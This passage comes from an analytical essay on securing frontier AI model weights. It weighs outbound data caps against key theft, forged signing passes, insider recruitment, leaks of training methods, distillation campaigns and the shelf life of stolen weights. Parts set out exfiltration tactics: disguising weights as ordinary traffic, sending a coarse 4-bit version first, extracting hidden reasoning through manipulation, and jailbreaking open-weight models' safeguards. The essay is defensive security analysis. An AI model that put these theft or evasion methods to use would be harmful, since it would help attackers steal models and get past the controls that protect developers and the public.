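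OpenAI says the engineer took no weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Prosecutors haven't alleged that a foreign government directed him, and what the device recorded, if anything, isn't public. He is presumed innocent. If the allegation is true, he was trying to record conversations, and an outbound limit would have made no difference.

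Neither of these cases involved weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since a company or government that discovered a theft might keep it secret.

### A decryption key and the copies it opens

Developers can encrypt stored weights so that a stolen file is unreadable without the key. A limit on outbound data does not delay theft of the key, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.

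But the key is useless without the encrypted file, which is as large as the weights. Encrypted data looks random, so a thief can't compress it without decrypting it first. A thief with the key would need the full 83 days to copy the encrypted file out of the illustrative internal system, but only about five days if they could first decrypt the weights inside the system and compress them 16-fold.

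Someone who has the key would therefore do better to look for a copy of the weights that isn't behind the outbound data cap. The delay the cap adds depends on where that copy is.

| Where the encrypted copy is | How a thief could get it | Delay from the developer's outbound limit |
|---|---|---|
| On servers behind the cap | Over the capped connection | The full transfer time |
| In a backup | From the backup system, or by taking the tapes or drives | None, unless the backup has its own cap and the thief uses the network |
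| At a cloud partner | From the partner's network or through its staff | None, unless the partner enforces a cap and the thief uses the network |
| On a drive in transit | By copying or stealing the drive | None |
| On a customer's own machines | From the customer's network or through its staff | None |

In January 2024, a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer the model, so no outbound limit on Mistral's own servers could have prevented the leak. Most developers of leading closed models don't give copies to ordinary customers, but they run the models in cloud partners' data centres. Outsiders don't know how many backups of the weights exist or whether the same key decrypts all of them.

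### Signing keys and running a model in place

Another kind of key, called a signing key, is a secret number used to prove who someone is. When an employee logs in, a server issues a digital pass and stamps it with the signing key. Other servers check the stamp before letting the employee in. A thief who has the key can make passes in anyone's name, and the servers will treat the thief as an authorised user.

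This happened to Microsoft in 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major breaches for the government, found in 2024 that a hacking group linked to China had forged passes with a stolen signing key and used them to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the group use it on business and government accounts too.

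The group had access for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that many customers didn't have because Microsoft charged extra for them. When the board published its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had got the key.

A cap sized to protect model weights would hardly have slowed this theft. Assuming one megabyte per email, the 60,000 emails total 60 gigabytes, which thieves could copy out in about 14 hours under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day. A 2-terabyte model is more than 30 times larger. If thieves used forged passes to open a developer's weight storage and copied the file over the network, the cap would still delay them by the usual transfer time.

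The thieves could avoid that delay by using the passes to run the model where it is and receiving only its answers. A thousandth of the illustrative internal system's daily allowance is 24 megabytes, enough for about 6 million tokens, or 4.5 million words, a day. The first answer would arrive in seconds, so the cap would not delay this use of the model. The contractors who used a stolen key to reach Mythos Preview did not need its weights either.

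The developer can end this kind of access, unlike the use of a stolen copy, by canceling the forged passes as soon as it discovers them. Its logs may also record every prompt. The thief can't retrain the model to remove its refusals unless the stolen access extends to the training systems.

Still, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats internal models both as valuable targets and as tools that can dramatically increase the harm a malicious insider does. For instance, an insider could ask a model that is good at hacking to find a way through the remaining defences around its own weights.

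### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025 with a separate security forecast. In the scenario, Chinese agents steal the best model of a fictional American company, using the account of an insider with administrator rights. They copy pieces of the weights from many servers at once and take the keys needed to decrypt them.

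The thieves still send the weights out over the network. In the scenario, the company limits outbound data, but only loosely, because the data centre normally sends out so much. The thieves disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary traffic and get the whole model out within hours.

That is plausible for a busy public service like the illustrative one, where a thief who used the whole connection would need 12 hours. Under the internal system's much lower cap, the same theft would take days or weeks unless the thieves could compress the file very heavily. In this scenario, the insider and the keys give the thieves access to the weights, but the theft succeeds quickly only because the cap is too high. A tight cap would have forced the fictional agents to get the weights out another way, such as having the insider carry a drive.

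### Hardware-held keys, second approvals and fewer copies

Defenders can make a decryption key much harder to steal by keeping it inside a chip. In the SL5 draft, each AI chip stores its keys in a separate secure part that the rest of the server can't read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only internally. Even an administrator can't copy the key, so a stolen drive or backup stays unreadable. The thief would have to break into the chip or find a way to make it release the weights. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response.

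Current chips don't fully meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some protection depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial products don't promise to withstand physical attacks. Existing chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Closing these gaps could take chip makers years.

Storing a signing key in hardware helps less. It stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the system allowed to use the key can still sign forged passes. The developer can end this by removing the intruder, whereas a thief with a copy of the key can forge passes until the developer replaces the key.

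Requiring two people to approve access to the weights, as Anthropic does, prevents one corrupt employee from gaining access alone. The benefit is much larger if few people have access. The table assumes, using an invented figure, that each person independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for an attacker.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
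|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Going from 100 people and one approval to 20 people and two approvals cuts the risk from 63% to 1.7%. RAND also prioritized reducing the number of people with access. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a state that knows about the two-approval rule can try to recruit two people, and the second person may not need to be corrupt. The intern who swiped Ding's badge testified that Ding hadn't told her why he was going to China, and said that colleagues often swiped badges for one another. A busy engineer might approve a colleague's request for the weights just as casually. The rule also covers only requests made through the official system, so it doesn't stop an intruder who gets in through a software flaw.

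Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, whom its security standard excludes.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights makes several kinds of theft harder, because there are fewer backups that a stolen key could unlock and fewer partner companies whose staff could be bribed. This is easiest for a model that only the developer's own researchers use, which might exist in two or three enclaves and a single well-guarded backup. A developer that serves customers around the world needs copies in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies. For those copies, it relies on its partners to enforce the cap on outbound data and control physical access, and on the chips to protect the keys.

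## Theft of training methods instead of weights

A thief who learns a model's training recipe, meaning how the developer made it, may be able to build similar models and later better ones, while copying the weights yields only one model. Skeptics of outbound limits point out that a recipe is a tiny amount of data, so the limits do nothing to protect what may be the more valuable secret.

### How small a recipe is

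*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), divides these methods into three groups. The first group shapes the main training run and includes the model's architecture, the way the developer selects and cleans training text, and the settings that keep a long run stable. The second improves the model afterwards, for instance by turning a text predictor into a useful assistant. The third makes a finished model cheaper to run or gets better answers out of it. Knowing what doesn't work is also valuable, because a rival can then skip the failed experiments.

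These secrets range from a trick that someone can explain in a few sentences to a complete training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. The table shows how long each would take to send through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second. The sizes are rough assumptions about typical documents and code, except in the first and last rows.

| What the thief sends | Size | Transfer time |
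|---|---|---|
| A trick explained in a few sentences | 500 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A 20-page design document, as plain text | 60 kilobytes | 0.05 seconds |
| A pipeline of 50,000 lines of code | 2 megabytes | 1.6 seconds |
| A larger code base with its documentation | 50 megabytes | 40 seconds |
| The weights of a large model | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days |

Tightening the cap can't fix this. For the 50-megabyte code base to take as long to steal as the weights, the cap would have to be 40,000 times lower, at 250 bits per second, which is about eight tokens a second shared among all the model's users. The theft wouldn't stand out in the traffic either, since 50 megabytes is less than a two-thousandth of what the 10-megabit-per-second connection can carry in a day.

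The cap may not affect a thief who wants training methods. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and limit the data leaving them, but researchers need the methods on their laptops, in shared documents and in chat messages, and they also know the methods from memory.

### How methods leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their study on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten of them in person, and the team also held eight interviews. The experts judged which classes of attacker could use each way of obtaining a secret and how well various defences would stop them. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stronger than necessary. Most of the twenty experts worked in security and only one was an expert in AI research, so the study is better evidence of how methods leak than of how much they are worth.

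It lists 44 attack vectors. RAND's earlier study of weights supplied 38 of them, and the other six are specific to methods:

- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- conversations designed to draw secrets out of someone who doesn't realise it
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks what it has learned

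The first five don't require the thief to touch the developer's network. The recorder that OpenAI's staff found in a meeting room would be an example of the fourth. Someone stealing methods might get everything they need from one recorded meeting, while someone who used a hidden microphone to learn a password would still have to steal the weights.

The researchers found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They conclude that methods have no natural "size defense". An outbound limit only protects things that are large, so it can't protect methods.

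The experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They gave similar ratings to attacks that use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems or tampered open-source software. These attacks take little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire code base might also show a restricted method to an employee who isn't supposed to see it.

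### Splitting the recipe up

The study's main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the secrets so that few people or computers hold all of them. Its example is a fictional company that has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr Chen, who chooses the company's training data, needs to know how the method depends on the mix of data.

With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At the second of the study's five security levels, the team that owns the recipe gives her a summary of the part she needs. At the third, the summary leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system flags the transfer as the first between those two teams. At the fourth, two people must approve the transfer, each team's files have separate encryption keys, and a hidden mark identifies Chen's copy. At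 the fifth, the two teams work in separate secure facilities, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

Dividing the recipe among separate groups of staff limits how much leaks much more than it reduces the chance of a leak. Suppose 100 people know the whole recipe and each has a 1% chance of secretly working for an attacker, the same invented figure used earlier for staff with access to the weights. The attacker then has a 63% chance of getting the recipe from at least one of them. If the company instead splits the recipe into four parts, each known to a different 25 people, the chance that the attacker has someone in all four groups is only 0.2%, but the chance of having someone in at least one is still 63%. If most of the recipe's value lies in one simple idea, losing the part that contains it could be nearly as bad as losing the whole recipe.

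Compartments also hinder researchers much more than an outbound limit does. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which the strictest compartments are designed to prevent. The fifth level bans remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel and calls for living quarters on site. The experts broadly agreed that strong protection would need burdensome measures like these, but disagreed about whether the protection would justify them.

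### How much methods matter

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. Then they looked at families of models that shared a recipe but used different amounts of computing, which showed how much capability extra computing buys. They credited any further improvement over time to better methods:

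yearly saving in computing = exp(gain from methods per year ÷ gain from computing) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Here, "the gain from computing" means the improvement from using about 2.7 times as much computing. On this estimate, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing. RAND's study quotes an older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, of about a threefold reduction a year.

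The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and the results ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. The estimate also counts better training data as part of the recipe, so a thief who stole a description of the methods but not the data might save much less.

On the same scale, Ho and colleagues found that the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would account for about 0.3 units of that, or a little over half, with a range from about a fifth to nine tenths. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, went further that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶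 operations to train. Kaplan has access to data that outsiders lack, so this is strong evidence that methods matter. But he also called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because developers need it to discover new methods.

Anthropic treats its methods as valuable. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Some of that information was hard to describe without revealing it. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold more than they need to, but the removal is also what one would expect if a few sentences could be worth stealing.

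### Who can use a stolen recipe

A thief who steals training methods still has to train a model. Stolen weights, by contrast, are useful almost immediately. A 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, though running it takes somewhat more memory.

Training can take a very large number of chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a plausible rate in practice for a recent chip, 30,000 chips would take about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The thief also needs suitable data, and engineers who can adapt the recipe to different equipment. A large AI company or a wealthy state could manage this, but a criminal gang almost certainly couldn't. A gang could still sell the recipe to someone with more resources.

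A training method may be worth more than any single model to those who can use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train the model to be more helpful. Someone who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on, even though the theft wouldn't have given them a working model.

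The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows that good methods can reduce the computing needed to train a competitive model, but that a developer still needs expensive hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while apparently using about a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. RAND's study cites analysts who estimated that the company had spent a total of around $1.6 billion on servers.

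A thief with little computing power may also gain less from the same training methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements that help a lot in large training runs help little, or even do harm, in small ones. In his invented example, a more efficient architecture saves only about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

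Stolen methods could partly make up for a shortage of chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in AI computing, rather than its few months' lead in research. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result sixfold each year, stealing methods three months ahead of the thief's own would be worth having about 1.6 times as much computing. Making up a ninefold shortage would take methods about 15 months ahead. If the gap in methods is only a few months, stealing them would help China but leave most of America's advantage in place.

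However, the number of actors who can use stolen training methods may be growing. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried about what Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations means for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If advanced models need that little computing, smaller, unmonitored clusters might be able to train them once the methods are known. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models and that the most capable ones could still have used more.

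### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or training methods, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors to distill them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, the answers would total about 64 gigabytes, less than 2% of what the illustrative public service sends out in a day. The cap also has to let these answers through, because each one goes to what looks like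 a paying customer.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) later described a wider effort, in which six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. They wrote that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs.

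The most valuable answers for this purpose include the model's reasoning, the working notes that developers usually hide from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported in September 2026 that someone had been extracting this reasoning since early July. They manipulated the model into reproducing it, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

Measures other than bandwidth limits have had some success in stopping distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic can presumably count only the distillers it has identified, so the true reduction may be smaller.

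Distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original, so a thief who wants the full model still has a reason to steal the weights.

### Which thieves want which secret

Outbound limits don't protect training methods, as skeptics point out, but they still have value because many thieves couldn't make use of the methods. Of these secrets, only the weights would give a gang or small state with 50 AI chips a leading model, so it can't get around the limit by stealing something smaller.

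Even a thief with plenty of chips may prefer the weights if time matters. In the examples above, copying 2 terabytes through the capped connection takes 18.5 days, while training a model from a stolen recipe takes 96 days on 30,000 chips, not counting preparation. The cap would have to delay the theft of the weights by several months before using the recipe became a faster way to get a comparable model.

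Training methods are often a better target than weights for a rival developer or a state with its own AI industry. Such thieves can already train large models, and they would benefit from the stolen methods for several model generations. Tightening the outbound data limit on weights does little to hinder them.

| Thief | Better target | Does an outbound limit delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal or terrorist group that wants an unguarded model | Weights | Yes, if the thief uses the capped network |
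| State with few AI chips or researchers | Weights | Yes, if the thief uses the capped network |
| State that urgently wants one model's abilities, such as hacking | Weights | Yes, if the thief uses the capped network |
| State or company that trains its own large models | Methods | No |
| Employee who plans to join or start a rival | Methods | No |
| Developer that wants a cheap imitation of some abilities | The model's answers | No |

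AI is making this division less clear. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A thief who stole a model that good at research could use it to develop new methods. That makes the weights more attractive to rival developers too, if they have enough computing power to run many copies and test their ideas.

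Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define each security level for methods by adding measures to the matching level for weights. At the fourth level, the measures for weights already include hardware-enforced limits on output. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Doing the opposite makes less sense, because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

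## How long stolen weights keep their value

If nobody notices a theft, an outbound limit helps only if the model loses value during the transfer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that an undetected theft may be harmless if the transfer takes longer than the model stays valuable.

One way to estimate shelf life is to ask when the thief could have downloaded something equally good for free. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and these open-weight models follow some months behind the best closed ones. Let L be the time between a closed model's release and the publication of an open-weight model that matches it, and let a be the closed model's age when the copying starts. Then:

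time of exclusive use = L − a − T

If the result is zero or less, the thief would have done better to wait for the free model.

### How quickly free models catch up

No public model stayed in the lead for long in the second half of 2026. Dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June and Fable 5.1 around 1 September, 84 days later. Fable 5.2 followed 69 days after that, on 9 November, but Fable 5.1 had already lost the lead. By late October, the research group Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first on its index of general capability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

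But a thief can't download those newer closed models either, so a stolen Fable 5.1 would still have been worth having in October. Its value to most thieves fell on 4 November, 64 days after its release, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with a matching score on the index that Raschka used. For a thief, those 64 days are more relevant than Raschka's headline figure of 93 days, or about three months, which runs to 3 December and so includes the 29 days after Kimi's release.

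Kimi also overtook Fable 5, which had gone unmatched for up to 148 days. Open-weight models come out every few months, and one release can overtake several closed models at once, so a thief can't know in advance how long a stolen model will stay ahead of the open ones.

Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain, because developers can't see the questions and so can't tune a model to them.

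The gap for hacking skills also looks longer than the general one. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Because the two organisations use different tests, it isn't clear whether the gap has grown or shrunk since the summer.

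Together these figures suggest that stolen weights keep their value for two to five months for general ability and four to seven for hacking, with ten months possible if the private tests are right. A state that develops its own models may value the theft less, because its unreleased models could match the stolen one before any public model does.

### A theft that takes 185 days

Suppose a thief starts copying a 2-terabyte model on the day of its release, through a connection capped at 10 megabits per second, and can use a tenth of that bandwidth. The transfer takes 185 days. If an open-weight model catches up after 90 days, the thief has only 49% of the file by then. The full copy arrives 95 days later, when the best open-weight model is probably better than the stolen one.

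The free model may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long hacking test costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude model that performed similarly.

The table shows the days of exclusive use for other transfer times and shelf lives. The same theft takes roughly twelve days if the thief can compress the weights 16-fold. An uncompressed theft from the busy public service takes an estimated hundred days if the thief can use half a percent of its traffic.

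| Shelf life | 12-day transfer | 100-day transfer | 185-day transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Fable 5.1) | 52 days | None | None |
| 90 days | 78 days | None | None |
| 200 days (hacking skills) | 188 days | 100 days | 15 days |
| 300 days (private tests) | 288 days | 200 days | 115 days |

A thief who starts late has even less time. If the weights keep their value for 90 days after release and the thief breaks in on day 60, only 30 days remain, and even a 12-day transfer cuts that to 18.

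### What faster progress does to shelf life

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If so, stolen weights will fall behind Anthropic's newest model sooner. Whether they also fall behind free models sooner depends on how fast the free models improve.

Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, so open-weight models have been gaining roughly 2 points a month. If every developer doubled its speed and the gap stayed at 8 points, open-weight models would close it in two months. But if only the closed developers doubled their speed, to 4 points a month, the gap would grow to 20 points in six months. Open-weight models would then need ten months to match a newly released closed model, so a stolen model would keep its value for longer, even though its developer would surpass it sooner.

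The evidence doesn't yet favour either case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate, which was for Anthropic alone, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis. It fell to 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. Distillation has the opposite effect, because it passes some of a closed model's progress on to its rivals.

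### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public comparisons count time from the day a closed model is released, but its developer has the model before then. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the comparison includes internal models.

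An intruder who is already inside can start copying the weights as soon as training ends. If the developer waits 60 days before releasing the model, and free models catch up 90 days after that, the stolen weights keep their value for 150 days. A 100-day transfer that starts when training ends then leaves 50 days of exclusive use, while one that starts at release leaves none. If the developer never releases the model, free models may take longer to catch up because outsiders can't distill it.

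Fortunately for the defender, a model that only staff use can also sit behind a much tighter cap, so the transfer takes longer too.

### Old models can still do harm

A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models when *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that it had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

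Proponents can answer that the theft adds no danger once a free model can do the same thing. For hacking, this is a fairly good answer for now, because the free models have few working safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

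But this means that how long a stolen dangerous model keeps its value depends on what other developers publish. If they stopped releasing models with dangerous skills, or governments banned such releases, a stolen copy could stay uniquely dangerous for years. Mozilla mentions that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Outbound limits can rely less on stolen models going out of date as the world gets better at keeping dangerous models out of circulation.

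Delay can also protect people who are using the model for defence. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They had about five months before an open-weight model with similar skills arrived. If a thief had begun copying Mythos Preview on the first day, a 12-day transfer would have left defenders less than two weeks ahead of the thief. A 100-day transfer would have given them 88 more days, preserving two thirds of their five-month head start, even if no one had noticed the theft.

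### When a few weeks are enough

How long a thief has exclusive use of a model is a poor measure of harm if the thief has one job in mind. A group that needs the model's help for ten days gets nearly everything it wants from a ten-day head start, so cutting its exclusive use from 78 days to 57 would barely matter.

Research is a more worrying case. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. Suppose a rival has the chips to run a stolen model at scale and no comparable model of its own. If the model speeds up the rival's research by a factor s, then:

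extra progress = (s − 1) × time of exclusive use

If a stolen model has a shelf life of 90 days, takes 12 days to transfer and doubles the speed of research, the rival gains 78 days of extra progress. If the shelf life shrinks to 30 days but the model makes research ten times as fast, the rival has only 18 days of shelf life left after the transfer but gains 162 days of extra progress. The tenfold figure is invented, and a shortage of computing power might well hold the rival back before research gets that fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

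Skeptics can use this calculation to argue that a shrinking shelf life won't make theft harmless, but it also shows that delay is more valuable when research is faster. Each extra day of transfer sets the rival back one day of progress when research runs at double speed and nine days when it runs at ten times the speed. In the second example, stretching the transfer from 12 days to 30 would eliminate the rival's entire gain, even if the developer never discovered the thief.

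### Half a model, or a model that changes

The 185-day thief has about half the file when the free model appears, and its value depends on the order in which the thief sent the data. A language model consists of layers that each work on the output of the layer before. A thief who copies whole layers in order has only the first half of the calculation and can't get sensible answers from it. Training replacements for the missing layers might be cheaper than training a whole model, but it would still take many chips and a lot of skill.

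A careful thief would instead send a rough version of every weight first and the finer digits later. If each weight is 16 bits, a 4-bit version is a quarter of the size and usually works nearly as well. The thief would have it on day 46, with 44 days left before the free model arrived. The theft can therefore succeed long before the last byte leaves. Many large models also divide their layers into "experts", only a few of which process any given token, so a thief might leave out the experts that matter least for the intended use.

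Even an unusable fragment of the weights can reveal part of the architecture, such as the dimensions of a few layers, and a rival might learn from that.

Replacing the model during a theft can set the thief back, but only if the new weights are very different. When the replacement comes from a fresh training run, none of the stolen pieces fit it. If a developer replaced its model this way every 69 to 84 days, the intervals between the Fable releases, a thief who needed 185 days would have only 37% to 45% of each model when the next one came out. A thief who started again with each release would never finish, while one who kept copying the old model would end up with a model two releases out of date, provided the developer still kept it on machines the thief could reach. Developers often do, since some customers continue to use older versions. To get the full benefit of replacement, a developer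 would have to delete old weights or protect them as tightly as new ones.

A light update sets the thief back much less. It typically changes the weights only slightly, so the pieces already stolen may still be useful, and the thief can send the small differences afterwards. Version numbers don't show which kind of change a release involved. Reshuffling the neurons, as Greenblatt proposes, could set the thief back without a new training run.

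### The shelf life each side needs

An undetected theft is harmless only if the weights' shelf life is shorter than the transfer time. The table compares this condition with current estimates for the 2-terabyte model, counting from its release.

| System, usable share and file size | Shelf life must be below | Do current estimates meet this? |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 0.5%, full size | 100 days | Only the shortest |
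| Public, 0.5%, 16-fold smaller | 6 days | No |
| Internal, 10%, full size | 2.3 years | Yes |
| Internal, 10%, 16-fold smaller | 52 days | No |
| Internal, 0.5%, 16-fold smaller | 2.9 years | Yes |

Proponents of outbound data limits can reasonably rely on delay alone only when very little data leaves the system and the thief can use only a small part of it to carry weights. They also have to assume that somebody will publish a comparable model.

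The skeptics' argument requires a shelf life longer than the transfer plus the time the thief needs to use the model. For a three-week transfer and a ten-day job, that is 31 days, and every current estimate is at least twice as long. Their broader claim, that three weeks of delay is worth almost nothing, is harder to support. If "almost nothing" means less than a tenth of the thief's exclusive use, the shelf life has to exceed 210 days. The private tests and the highest estimates for hacking are about that long, but most estimates based on general ability are much shorter.

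## How fast detection and response must be

A stolen model usually stays useful for longer than the transfer takes, so an outbound limit helps most if the defender cuts the connection before the copy is complete. To do so, the defender must notice the theft, decide what to do and cut the connection in less than T.

A developer can rehearse the last two steps, which make up the response time, R, to learn roughly how long they take. The time to notice is harder to predict because it depends on luck and on how well the thief hides.

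### The thief's odds

Suppose the defender has the same chance, p, of noticing the theft on each day of the transfer. An alarm in the final R days comes too late, so the thief only has to stay unnoticed for the first T − R days:

chance that the thief finishes = (1 − p)^(T − R)

This applies when T is longer than R. Otherwise, the thief finishes even if the alarm goes off in the first minute. Brown and colleagues used a similar formula without a response time, so an alarm one minute before the theft ends counts as a win for the defender.

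The table shows the thief's odds when the response takes two days. The detection chances are invented.

| Transfer time | Thief's odds if p is 1% a day | Thief's odds if p is 10% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 5 days | 97% | 73% |
| 18.5 days | 85% | 18% |
| 185 days | 16% | Almost zero |

At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 4.4 hours, and only an automatic cut-off can stop it. For longer transfers, better detection helps more than a faster response, as long as the response takes days, not weeks. With an 18.5-day transfer and p at 10%, cutting the response time from two days to an hour lowers the thief's chance of success only from 18% to 14%, while lengthening it to ten days raises that chance to 41%.

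Nobody outside the developers knows the true value of p. Brown and colleagues assumed 0.1% a day because they expected thieves to adjust their activity to keep the risk low. At that rate, thieves would complete 98% of the 18.5-day thefts and 83% of the 185-day ones.

### Why a constant daily chance is unrealistic

A faster theft is easier to see, so p, the daily chance of being caught, should depend on how much of the connection the thief uses. A thief who fills the 10-megabit connection needs 18.5 days to send 2 terabytes, and one who uses a tenth of it needs 185. Suppose the faster thief's daily risk is 10%. If the slower thief's is 1%, the slower thief has a 16% chance of finishing and the faster one 18%, so going slowly doesn't help. If the slower thief's daily risk is only 0.1%, that thief's chance of finishing rises to 83%.

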